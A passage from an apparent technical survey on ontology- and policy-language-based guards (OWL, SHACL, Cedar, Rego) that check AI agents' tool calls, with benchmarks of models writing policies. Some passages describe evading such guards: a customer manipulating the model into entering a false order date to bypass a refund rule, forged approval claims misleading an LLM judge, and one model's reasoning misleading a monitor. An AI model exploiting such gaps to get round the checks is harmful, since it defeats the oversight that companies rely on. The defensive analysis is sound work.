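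Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2014), in *The usability of description logics*, measured such misreadings. They gave 12 researchers at the Open University 21 questions, each with some OWL statements and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. All 12 knew at least a little logic and OWL, and a third rated themselves OWL experts. Sixteen of the questions drew at most two wrong answers each. The other five were harder:

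| What the question tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "not (A and B)" | 25% |
| Whether a subproperty of a transitive property is also transitive | 33% |
| What follows if a property has at most one value | 50% |
| An inference from "some" | 67% |
| The overlap of two broad classes | 75% |

The question about "not (A and B)" had a nearly identical version with "or" in place of "and", which 92 percent answered correctly. "Not (A or B)" covers only the case where neither holds, while "not (A and B)" covers three cases, because it excludes only things that are both. Warren and colleagues suggest that many people reading "not (A and B)" think only of the "neither" case.

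Suppose the company lets the agent issue a refund without approval only if the refund is neither large nor going to a new bank account. An author with this misconception might write:

```
sh:not [ sh:and ( ex:LargeRefundShape
                  ex:NewAccountShape ) ]
```

| Refund | Policy | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars to the usual card | no approval needed | no approval needed |
| 800 dollars to the usual card | approval needed | no approval needed |
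| 50 dollars to a new account | approval needed | no approval needed |
| 800 dollars to a new account | approval needed | approval needed |

An author who tests one ordinary refund and one very suspicious refund will get the right result both times. Replacing *sh:and* with *sh:or* fixes the shape.

With only 12 participants, the true rate behind the 25 percent figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. The gap between "and" and "or" is too large to blame on chance, though, and Warren and colleagues cite a similar gap, 18 against 89 percent, among people without training in logic. Their participants also made more mistakes when the right answer was "no". They tended to accept conclusions that did not follow, which is worrying in someone who reviews a security policy.

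The study tested reading, not writing, and it left out numbers and counts, which the refund policies need. Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2015), in *Making Sense of Description Logics*, extended the work to statements that combine two quantifiers, such as "some" inside "only". *Improving comprehension of Knowledge Representation languages* presents three studies in which alternative wording improved people's understanding of description logic.

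### Exceptions that lawyers can read

Lawyers had trouble with a different construct. Satoh and colleagues, who developed the legal reasoning language PROLEG, found that lawyers and law students preferred explicit exceptions to negation as failure, and they changed the language accordingly. Here is the hospital exemption in both styles:

```
Negation as failure:
  needs_approval(R) :- large(R), not hospital(R).

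Explicit exception:
  needs_approval(R) <= large(R).
  exception(needs_approval(R), hospital(R)).
```

In the second version, the general rule reads like the sentence in the policy, and the sales team can add its exemption without editing the finance team's line. But a preference is weaker evidence than an error rate, and people can still write an exception that is too broad. Core SHACL has no construct for explicit exceptions.

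### Language models writing SHACL

A company could instead ask a language model to translate its policy. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (Zhou, Bobet and Acosta, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 on 234 English descriptions, each paired with a correct SHACL version. The descriptions came from fields such as invoicing, chemistry and public procurement. Each prompt included one worked example and the exact ontology terms the answer needed.

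All four models wrote almost flawless SHACL syntax, and Gemini made no syntax errors. The others occasionally used keywords that SHACL does not have, such as *sh:if* and *sh:then*. The models had more trouble getting the meaning right, and their results varied considerably between datasets. They struggled most with multi-step paths and with combinations of "or" and "not".

One recurring mistake was to shorten a two-step path to its first step. For the rule that two managers must approve, a model that left out the employee numbers would write valid SHACL that lets Kim approve twice. Another mistake was to drop the condition from a conditional rule. A refund shape with that mistake would require approval for every refund, which is safer but would annoy many customers.

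Real policies are probably harder to translate than these descriptions. A model drafted most of the descriptions from the finished shapes, and people then checked that nothing was missing, while a company's policy often leaves things out. The benchmark also excludes constraints that contain SPARQL, so it doesn't test rules like the refund cap.

The test set in *Text2SHACL* (Appold, 2025) consists of 21 descriptions, written by officials, of who qualifies for a German social benefit, along with 314 invented applicants. Two domain experts independently annotated the texts to check the reference SHACL shapes. Seven open models, all now old, wrote shapes from the same texts.

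Without a worked example, Mistral Large had the best syntax, with 64 percent of its outputs well-formed. Those well-formed shapes accepted 96 percent of eligible applicants, but they also accepted almost everyone else, so fewer than 2 percent of the applicants they accepted were eligible. The main cause was probably that Mistral never named the right target node to check, so many of its shapes probably selected nothing.

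One worked example with reasoning steps corrected almost all of the targets. The average share of accepted applicants who were eligible rose to about 35 percent, counting unusable outputs as zero. For a guard, an engineer can avoid the target problem by setting the target to *ex:currentAction* and having the model write only the conditions.

### Language models writing data-use policies

*From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), W3C's RDF vocabulary for permissions, prohibitions and duties concerning data and other goods. It used 12 cases from the cultural sector and reports accuracy of up to 91.95 percent. The paper prints the calculation as 217/336, which is 65 percent, but 217/236 gives the reported figure, so the denominator is probably a misprint.

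More importantly, the score mostly measures form. SHACL shapes check, for instance, that each policy has an action and that each constraint has an operator. In one of the paper's examples, a museum may display a painting in Germany but not in the USA. A model that swapped the two countries would still meet all nine listed criteria.

*AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) scored grammar and meaning separately on 770 cases. Its system splits complicated texts, checks the output with SHACL and sends errors back to the model. With GPT-4.1, the system scored 99.9 percent for grammar and 97.9 percent for meaning. With the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it scored 92.0 and 72.4 percent.

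To score meaning, one model listed the points in the original text and two others judged how well the policy covered each. This method can detect a missing condition, but it may overlook a permission that the text never gave. It also averages over points, although one wrong point can make a policy unsafe. If each point were independently right 97.9 percent of the time, about a fifth of policies with ten points would contain an error.

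### Language models writing access rules

NL2SHACL-Bench and *Text2SHACL* contain no security policies for software, so neither study shows how well a model would write a guard's shapes. The nearest evidence comes from Cedar, an access-control language. A Cedar policy allows a request if at least one of its *permit* rules applies and none of its *forbid* rules does.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked models to write Cedar policies for 375 scenarios in a single attempt. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every check in the scenario's plan:

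| Model | Valid policies | Checks passed, on average | Policies that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 71.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 73.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 80.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 81.7% | 48.0% |

Two of the strongest models of 2026 thus wrote valid policies almost every time and fully correct ones about a third of the time. One requirement in the dataset shows how this happens. Finance managers can issue payments, but only in business hours. The invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is on the company network. The natural mistake is to write the network exception as a separate rule:

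```
Intended:  manager ∧ hours ∧ (approved ∨ network)

Written:   (manager ∧ hours ∧ approved)
           ∨ (manager ∧ network)
```

A manager on the company network can now issue payments at three in the morning. The same mistake is easy to make with the "or" in the refund shape. If the company limits refunds to orders from the past 90 days, and the author adds this condition to every alternative except the one for hospitals, hospitals can get refunds on orders of any age.

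The low scores may be partly due to ambiguous texts, because a scenario's plan fixes one reading of its requirement and a model that chose another defensible reading would fail. The two Qwen models had trained on scenarios from the same 44 domains, which probably taught them the expected readings as well as the logic. A similar effect could help a company that trains a model on its own vocabulary. When all the scenarios came from one invented organisation, about a thousand training cases were enough for a model to solve nearly all new combinations of requirements.

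An earlier study, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), also reports valid syntax and good results on simple specifications, but concludes that precise policies need carefully structured prompts. It is unclear whether the Cedar figures also apply to SHACL. SHACL could well be harder for this purpose, because an author also has to choose targets and decide what missing data means.

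### Test cases

A syntax checker cannot detect these errors, because it never compares the policy with what the company wants. Test cases make that comparison for particular requests. The payment rule has four yes-or-no conditions, so there are 16 possible cases and a program can run them all. The intended and written versions give different results in two of them, where a manager on the company network pays outside business hours, with or without an approved invoice.

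Policies with more conditions have too many combinations to test them all, so the author has to choose which to test. Good candidates are amounts just above and below each limit, a missing record for each condition, and each exception combined with each restriction that it should not lift. An engineer can then delete one constraint at a time from the shapes and rerun the tests. If no test fails, the tests don't cover the deleted constraint.

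The suite needs enough requests that should pass and enough that should fail. In Appold's experiment, the well-formed shapes from a model called QwQ classified 94 percent of applicants correctly but accepted only 16 percent of the eligible ones. So few applicants qualified for any particular benefit that a shape rejecting everyone would have classified about 98 percent correctly.

The person who owns the policy should decide the expected test results, because a model that writes the shapes and the tests can put the same misreading into both.

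### Counterexamples and expert review

A program can also search for a request that the policy handles wrongly. For this it needs a formal statement of what the policy should do. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use *floors* and *ceilings*. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow. If P is the set of requests that the policy permits, the condition is

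floor ⊆ P ⊆ ceiling

For the refund policy, a floor could contain all refunds of up to 500 dollars, while the ceiling would exclude larger ones that lack approval. Cedar's analysis tool checks both conditions over all possible requests. When one fails, the tool usually returns a request as a counterexample. The model then revises the policy and the tool checks it again. For SHACL, such comparisons may never finish. In the NL2SHACL-Bench experiment, the theorem prover ran out of time on a large share of the procurement shapes.

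When given ready-made floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in its benchmark. In a second test, AutoCedar's policy matched the reference policy in 178 of the 200 cases that had one, while the same model writing policies directly matched it in 132. These results suggest that a model can usually satisfy a precise target, and that much of the remaining difficulty is in stating the target correctly.

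AutoCedar therefore has a reviewer approve the target in small pieces before the model writes the policy. The reviewer, either a person or another model, sees each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from. The vocabulary needs the same review. Suppose a musician wants fellow band members to be able to download a new album. If the vocabulary gives each user only a role, such as "band member", the rule lets members of any band download it. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can catch this mistake, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

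The musician might approve `principal.role == "band member"` without noticing the mistake, much as trained researchers misread "not (A and B)". Asking the musician whether a member of another band may download the album would be better.

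## Ontology-based access control in deployed systems

Amazon and Google both offer gates that check an AI agent's tool calls before they run, and neither uses an ontology. Gaia-X, a European data-sharing scheme, does routinely use SHACL to check what organisations state about themselves. The idea of writing agents' permissions in OWL is older than any of these systems.

### Agent policies in the 2000s

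Long before language models, researchers built software agents that acted on someone's behalf and exchanged messages with other programs. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Andrzej Uszok and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed KAoS, a set of services for controlling such agents. They wrote its policies first in DAML and later in its successor, OWL. A KAoS policy authorises, forbids or requires a class of actions, or waives a requirement. Because the actions form an ordinary OWL class, a reasoner can find conflicts in advance. If one policy authorises some messages and another forbids an overlapping class, the reasoner detects the overlap, and the policy with the higher priority takes precedence.

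Lalana Kagal and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, developed Rei at about the same time. Its policies can state rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, where a dispensation releases an agent from an obligation. Rei also adds variables to OWL, so a policy can link separate conditions, for instance by requiring two people to belong to the same group. Separate rules settle conflicts between policies, for example by letting prohibitions override rights. Rei evaluates policies but leaves enforcement to other software.

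Both systems had explicit priorities and distinct notions of permission and obligation, which core SHACL still lacks. But both were research systems, and their agents ran programs that people had written. They are good evidence that engineers can express agent policies with OWL, though much weaker evidence that such policies can guard a language model that can write its own queries and commands.

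The more recent OWL guard ARGOS has not got much further towards deployment. Pathirage and colleagues present it as a design pattern, and the only current use they list is their own SQL example.

### Checking credentials in Gaia-X

Organisations in Gaia-X offer each other data and cloud services. A provider describes itself and its services in signed RDF documents called credentials. Gaia-X's compliance service checks these against SHACL shapes and runs some other consistency checks. If the documents pass, it returns a signed credential as proof.

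*XFSC* (Arnold, Baydoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that runs similar checks before listing a service. It checks syntax first, then signatures, then SHACL shapes. The shapes use a small part of core SHACL: value counts, numeric ranges, text patterns, types, and lists of allowed values.

The catalogue also checks that each description belongs to a supported class (participant, service offering or resource) or to a declared subclass of one. SHACL does not do this by default, which is why a refund labelled *ex:Payout* was not tested against the refund shape. The operator can switch the check off to store other kinds of credentials, and should then write shapes for them.

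Two limits showed up in practice. The catalogue merges everyone's shapes into one set, which makes it awkward to require different things of the same class in different places. For example, an address may need only a country code when it belongs to a participant, but every field when it belongs to a data centre, so whoever writes the shapes has to target addresses by role. Arnold and colleagues also found that SHACL could not express one Gaia-X rule, which requires the information behind a company's registration numbers to be consistent if it gives several. That information presumably sits in outside registers, which a SHACL checker does not consult.

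These checks decide who and what gets into the catalogue. Gaia-X uses other tools to decide whether a particular customer may use particular data. According to its architecture document, providers write these policies in ODRL, the W3C vocabulary for permissions and duties, and a program uses SPARQL to compare them with what the customer says it intends to do. A provider might, for example, allow use for a fixed number of days. *Architecture Document Summary 2025* (2025) still uses ODRL for these policies. Even the catalogue relies on ordinary user roles for its own security. Administrators may change the schemas, and users may upload descriptions only for their own organisation.

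A statement can pass the SHACL check and still be false. A provider can name the data protection laws that apply to its service, but Gaia-X's *Service & Subclasses* warns that doing so is not a verified statement of compliance.

The scheme is in use on a modest scale. When Arnold and colleagues wrote, the German Culture Dataspace had more than ten participating institutions and was moving from a demonstration to regular operation. Several mobility projects also used the catalogue.

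### Two gates for AI agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its gate in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate sits between the agent and its tools and applies policies written in Cedar. It blocks every call that no policy permits and hides from the language model any tool that the policies would always block.

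An administrator can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. A program then checks that each policy refers to real tools and arguments, and an analysis tool looks for policies that allow everything, block everything or contain impossible conditions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer can be both, so the rule permits nothing, and whoever wrote it probably meant "or".

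Google's gate, called a semantic governance policy, works quite differently. Despite the name, it has no ontology. "Semantic" means that a language model interprets rules written in plain English, which Google Cloud does not translate into a policy language. A decision takes four steps:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and a gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent.
2. The gateway uses the agent's identity to find the rules that apply to it.
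3. A policy engine receives the proposed call, the rules, the list of tools, the user's request and the chat history. Its language model judges whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If either answer is no, the gateway replaces the call with a refusal and a reason.

One of Google's sample rules allows refunds only up to $80. The first test can also stop a call that no rule covers. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, the engine can block the email because the user didn't request it. Administrators can turn this test off.

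Comparing intentions is hard in OWL or SHACL, so a language model is a sensible choice for that part. It seems a poor choice for a limit like "80 dollars or less", which ordinary code can check exactly. Google presents the gate as an addition to conventional access rules, which remain essential and can enforce rules such as approval limits for each employee's role.

To check the 800-dollar refund, the gate would also need data from the staff directory and the approval system, which its documented inputs do not include. Without that data, it can detect Kim's approval only if the approval appears in the conversation, perhaps because the agent looked it up with another tool. If a customer writes "Kim has approved this", the language model must not treat the claim as proof. The extra context could also mislead the judge, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

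Both companies therefore use language models, but at different stages. AWS's model translates a rule into a policy once, and reading or testing that policy can reveal a mistranslation. Google's model interprets the rule again for each call, so testing a rule today gives less assurance about tomorrow's calls. This difference narrows when an AWS policy relies on a classifier to check each request. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a Cedar policy that blocks a request when a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, crosses a threshold. Cedar compares the score with the threshold exactly, but the score can still be wrong.

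### What Cedar can express

With an application that supplies the necessary facts, the refund policy fits into one Cedar rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount <= 500 ||
  ( context has approver &&
    context.approver in Role::"manager" &&
    context.approver != principal )
};
```

Here *principal* is the requester and *context* holds the facts about the call. The *in* operator follows chains of groups, so a regional manager counts as a manager if the regional managers' group belongs to the managers' group. Cedar can therefore make the inference that a guard most often needs from an ontology. It has no equivalent of an OWL definition, which could classify a customer as a hospital based on other facts about the customer.

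Cedar also cannot follow a property from each member of a set. For example, a rule might require an order to have an approver from every department whose goods it contains. SHACL can follow the property from the approvers to their departments. With Cedar, the application must first collect both sets of departments, and the policy then tests whether the approvers' departments include all the goods' departments. The application must also supply the running total for the monthly refund cap, because Cedar has no loops or memory.

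Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source program for checking requests and configurations. It can search through lists, count and add, so an author can write the refund cap itself in Rego if the application supplies the log. Rego is based on Datalog, as is W3C's new rule language. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, compare the two languages:

| | Cedar | Rego |
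|---|---|---|
| If no rule applies | refuse | the author decides |
| If a permission and a prohibition both apply | refuse | the author decides |
| Groups within groups | built in | the author calls a graph function |
| Time for a typical decision | linear in the policy | polynomial |
| Worst case | polynomial | exponential |
| Comparing any two policies | always possible | no general method |

Most of these researchers worked at AWS, which created Cedar. In their tests, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The difference hardly matters for an agent, because a language model often needs seconds to respond, while Rego's median time in one of the three applications rose to 676 microseconds at the largest size.

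### Why Cedar policies are comparable

Cedar's analysis tool translates two sets of policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a request that one set allows and the other blocks. If the solver finds none, the two sets are equivalent.

Groups make the analysis difficult because a solver might return a case in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which Cedar's data never allows. Adding a rule that forbids such circles for all teams can make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that each policy can refer to only a limited number of entities. The condition *principal in resource.readers*, for example, involves the principal, the resource and its group of readers. Their tool states the rules about circles and chains of membership for these entities only, and they prove that this is enough. Encoding and solving took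 75 milliseconds on average for the policies they tested.

Cedar policies can be analyzed decidably because the language leaves out features such as searching an unlimited list of approvers. With that feature, there would be no fixed limit on how many things have to be checked to evaluate a policy. The undecidability proofs for SHACL also depend on the lack of such a limit.

In discussing Rego, Cutler and colleagues point out that no program can decide whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent. The classic proof uses recursion, which OPA reports as an error, so it does not apply directly to Rego. But equivalence is probably undecidable for Rego too, because rules with negation can express any ordinary first-order query over a database even without recursion, and equivalence is undecidable for those queries.

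*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog for a guard. Recursive rules can follow a reporting chain of any length, or track confidential data through several steps. Every check ends with a single result. Analyses run before deployment are useful, but they are not always complete when the policy is fully recursive.

AWS's example of a policy comparison shows why companies want such a tool. A rule permits bulk discounts except on limited editions. An engineer adds a condition so that the exception covers only orders of more than 200 limited-edition items. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks stricter. The tool reports the new policy as "more permissive".

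### Access rules that failed

Developers make mistakes in deployed policy languages, and several resemble the ones that OWL and SHACL allow. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,159 defects in Rego policies from public software projects, each with the developer's repair. In 196 of them, the policy passed OPA's syntax and type checks but failed its tests. Another 81 first showed up as missing data or data in an unexpected form.

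One of their examples concerns Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines. A rule is meant to refuse any new unit of software that lacks the labels *app*, *env* and *owner*. It reads the unit's list of labels and then looks for missing ones. If the unit has no list at all, the first step gives no value, Rego treats the whole condition as undefined, and the unit is accepted even though it lacks all three labels. The corrected rule uses an empty list when no list exists, so all three labels count as missing.

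SHACL's *sh:minCount* would have caught that case, but the refund cap in SPARQL has the same weakness as the faulty Rego rule.

The collection cannot show how common such mistakes are, because Zhang and colleagues included a defect only if OPA's checker or a test detected it. A prohibition that silently fails and has no test would be missing from their data.

Cedar has a related problem with missing facts. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a policy that causes an error while it runs has no effect on the decision. This is safe for a *permit* rule, but if a *forbid* rule fails because a fact is missing, another rule may permit the action. Cedar's validator can require the policy's author to check that an optional fact is present before using it. This prevents the error, but the author still has to choose what happens when the fact is absent. If the *forbid* rule doesn't apply in that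 case, another rule may still permit the action.

In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement limits refunds to 500 dollars or less, but the policy tests for amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. An analysis of the policy alone cannot find this mistake, because the rule has no logical error. Checking the policy against a separate statement of what it must allow, like the floors in AutoCedar, would reveal it.

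The second slip, which could cost money, is in a sample rule from AWS's post about Cedar. The rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, but it takes the order date from the tool's input. According to the post, the language model writes that input. A customer who gets the model to enter a recent date can therefore bypass the rule, unless the refund function checks the date itself. The customer's tier is safer because it comes from a signed login token that the model cannot change. AWS reports no loss from these sample policies.

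The same question applies to Kim's approval. AWS lists the login token and the tool's arguments among the facts a policy can use, but it doesn't list an approval system. If the approval is passed as an argument, the model has written it, so the company should make the refund function look up the approval instead. Part of the policy is then outside Cedar.

The published failures in Gaia-X mostly concern admission. One user labelled a service both as a Gaia-X service offering and as a "survey result data offering", a class from the user's own field. The compliance service wrongly refused this legitimate provider because its code had to recognise every label. The user's report, *Support of domain specific types in verifiable presentation*, suggests requiring only one known label. The mandatory facts would still be checked, since the shape for service offerings would still apply.

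Release notes from Gaia-X (2025) record errors that could make a check too strict or too lenient. The developers changed one criterion to require one type of physical resource instead of all of them, correcting the same confusion of "some" with "every" that affected the refund shape. They also added a criterion that had been missing from the checks for Level 3, the highest of the scheme's three labels. Before that, the service could presumably have awarded the label to an offering that did not meet the criterion, though the notes mention no such case.

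### Wrong links in a medical hierarchy

Errors in ontologies built for other uses also matter here, because the same errors would cause wrong access decisions. The best evidence comes from SNOMED CT, an international terminology for medical records with about 370,000 concepts. Its hierarchy states, for example, that one disease is a kind of another. In 2011, Rector and colleagues examined the part that covers the most common clinical terms and judged the hierarchy unreliable.

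Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how such errors affect searches. They started with 812 missing links that medical or terminology experts had confirmed in earlier studies. SNOMED CT's maintainers had fixed 368 of these by September 2023. Hao and colleagues used 407 of the rest, along with 48 links that were present but wrong, and ran searches over the records of about seven million patients.

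One of the repaired errors shows the mechanism. The 2019 version did not list inflammation of the anterior tibial vein, in the lower leg, as a kind of tibial vein inflammation. A search for the general condition therefore missed patients whose records contained only the specific one. If N(p) is the set of patients found by searching for condition p, and c is the condition that should be below it, the share of the right patients that the search finds is

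|N(p)| / |N(p) ∪ N(c)|

Missing links significantly lowered the share of patients belonging in the results who were retrieved, and wrong links significantly lowered the share of retrieved patients who belonged there. The study does not estimate how common errors are in SNOMED CT as a whole, because earlier researchers had used programs to look for likely errors.

A guard could use the same hierarchy to decide which records an agent may read. The effect of an error then depends on the kind of rule:

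| Error | Rule that permits a category | Rule that forbids a category |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | refuses wrongly | permits wrongly |
| Wrong link | permits wrongly | refuses wrongly |

Suppose a rule hides all records of a sensitive condition, and a search for the condition finds 900 of the 1,000 patients who have it. The agent can read the sensitive records of the other 100. It may also see some sensitive records of the 900. Hao and colleagues' measure counts a patient with two records of the condition as found even if only one is linked properly, but the guard would still show the other record.

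Some errors come from confusing kinds with parts. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, found that SNOMED CT's hierarchy mixed the two and concluded that this impedes formal reasoning. A company could make the same mistake in its customer directory by listing a hospital's gift shop as a kind of hospital. A rule that exempts hospitals' refunds from a manager's approval would then exempt the shop's refunds too.

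Similar concepts can also have different definitions. *Dissimilarities in the Logical Modeling of Apparently Similar Concepts in SNOMED CT* found at least one inconsistency in 30 percent of a random sample of 60 groups of similar medical procedures. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* counted 852 patterns in how editors had defined concepts, 92 percent of them in the sections on clinical findings and procedures. Many differences are legitimate, because surgery and imaging need different descriptions. But a rule tested on one procedure may not work for another.

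A correct hierarchy can still group concepts in a way that doesn't suit a policy. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* gives the example of diabetes in pregnancy, which a researcher may or may not want to include under diabetes. Old records can also contain codes that SNOMED CT has since retired, some with no current equivalent, so a rule that names only current categories may miss those records. A company that uses a large external ontology should list everything that falls under each category its rules mention, and have the policy's owner review the list after every ontology update.

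### Records that are not quite the same

Another documented problem is the misuse of *owl:sameAs*, OWL's identity property. In 2010, Halpin and colleagues found that people on the Web also apply it to things that are only similar or closely related. They found this problem in linked public data, not in access control.

In a guard, one mistaken identity link can affect many records. Identity works in both directions and along chains, so a reasoner merges all records connected by a series of links. Suppose the company has five linked records for St Luke's hospital and four for a charity that raises money for it. One mistaken link between the two groups makes the reasoner treat 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of records as the same organisation. The charity then gets the hospital's exemption under all four of its names, and any fraud investigation into the charity also applies to the hospital.

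SHACL without inference ignores the link, which avoids this error but leaves Kim's two accounts separate. A safer design gives the guard a narrower property, such as *same employee*, that only the personnel system can write. Access decisions should not use links from public data.

### Secrets that follow from permitted facts

An agent can also reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose the company forbids the agent to disclose which customers are under investigation for fraud. An employee who may not know this asks the agent three separate questions and gets three permitted answers:

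1. Refund 17 is on hold.
2. Refund 17 is for order 5521.
3. The customer for order 5521 is the bakery.

The company's ontology, which every employee can read, contains one more statement:

HeldRefund ⊑ ∃forOrder.∃customer.UnderInvestigation

It means that every refund on hold is for an order from a customer under investigation. Refund 17 is on hold, so at least one of its orders is from a customer under investigation. If each refund has exactly one order and each order has exactly one customer, that order is 5521 and that customer is the bakery. The employee can then deduce the secret that the bakery is under investigation, although none of the three answers contains it.

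A SHACL shape that searches each answer for the forbidden fact finds nothing. OWL suits this problem much better. Let O be the ontology, F the facts already disclosed to this person, m the next answer and s the secret. The guard should allow the answer only if

O ∪ F ∪ {m} ⊭ s

which means that the secret does not follow from the ontology and the facts together. The reasoner must leave out the company's other records, because they contain the secret and the test would always fail. Its open-world reading is exactly right for this, since the employee knows only part of what is true.

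The test also has gaps. If the agent refuses to give a refund's status only when the customer is under investigation, the refusal reveals the investigation. The agent has to withhold the status of every refund from this employee, or describe them all as "in progress". Two employees can also infer the secret by combining their answers, and one employee may be able to infer it from something everyone in the office knows but the ontology lacks. The company might do better to let refunds go on hold for several reasons, so that the status reveals less.

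### No published incident with an AI agent

No published report describes an ontology-based guard that let an AI agent do harm. This is weak evidence that such guards are safe, because very few seem to exist outside research. KAoS and Rei controlled other kinds of agents, Gaia-X uses SHACL mainly for admission, and the gates from AWS and Google do not use ontologies.

Even a larger number of deployments might produce no public record of failures. Suppose twenty companies used such guards, and each guard wrongly permitted one harmful action every two years on average, for a total of ten a year. If companies published one in twenty of these cases, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no published case in a given year would be about 61 percent.

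Wrong permissions are also hard to notice. A refund that passed because of a false link looks like any other permitted refund in the guard's log. An investigator who finds the cause may well report it as a data error without mentioning the ontology. Zhang and colleagues could collect more than a thousand Rego defects because developers had published their policies, tests and repairs. Researchers have no comparable collection of defects in ontology-based guards.
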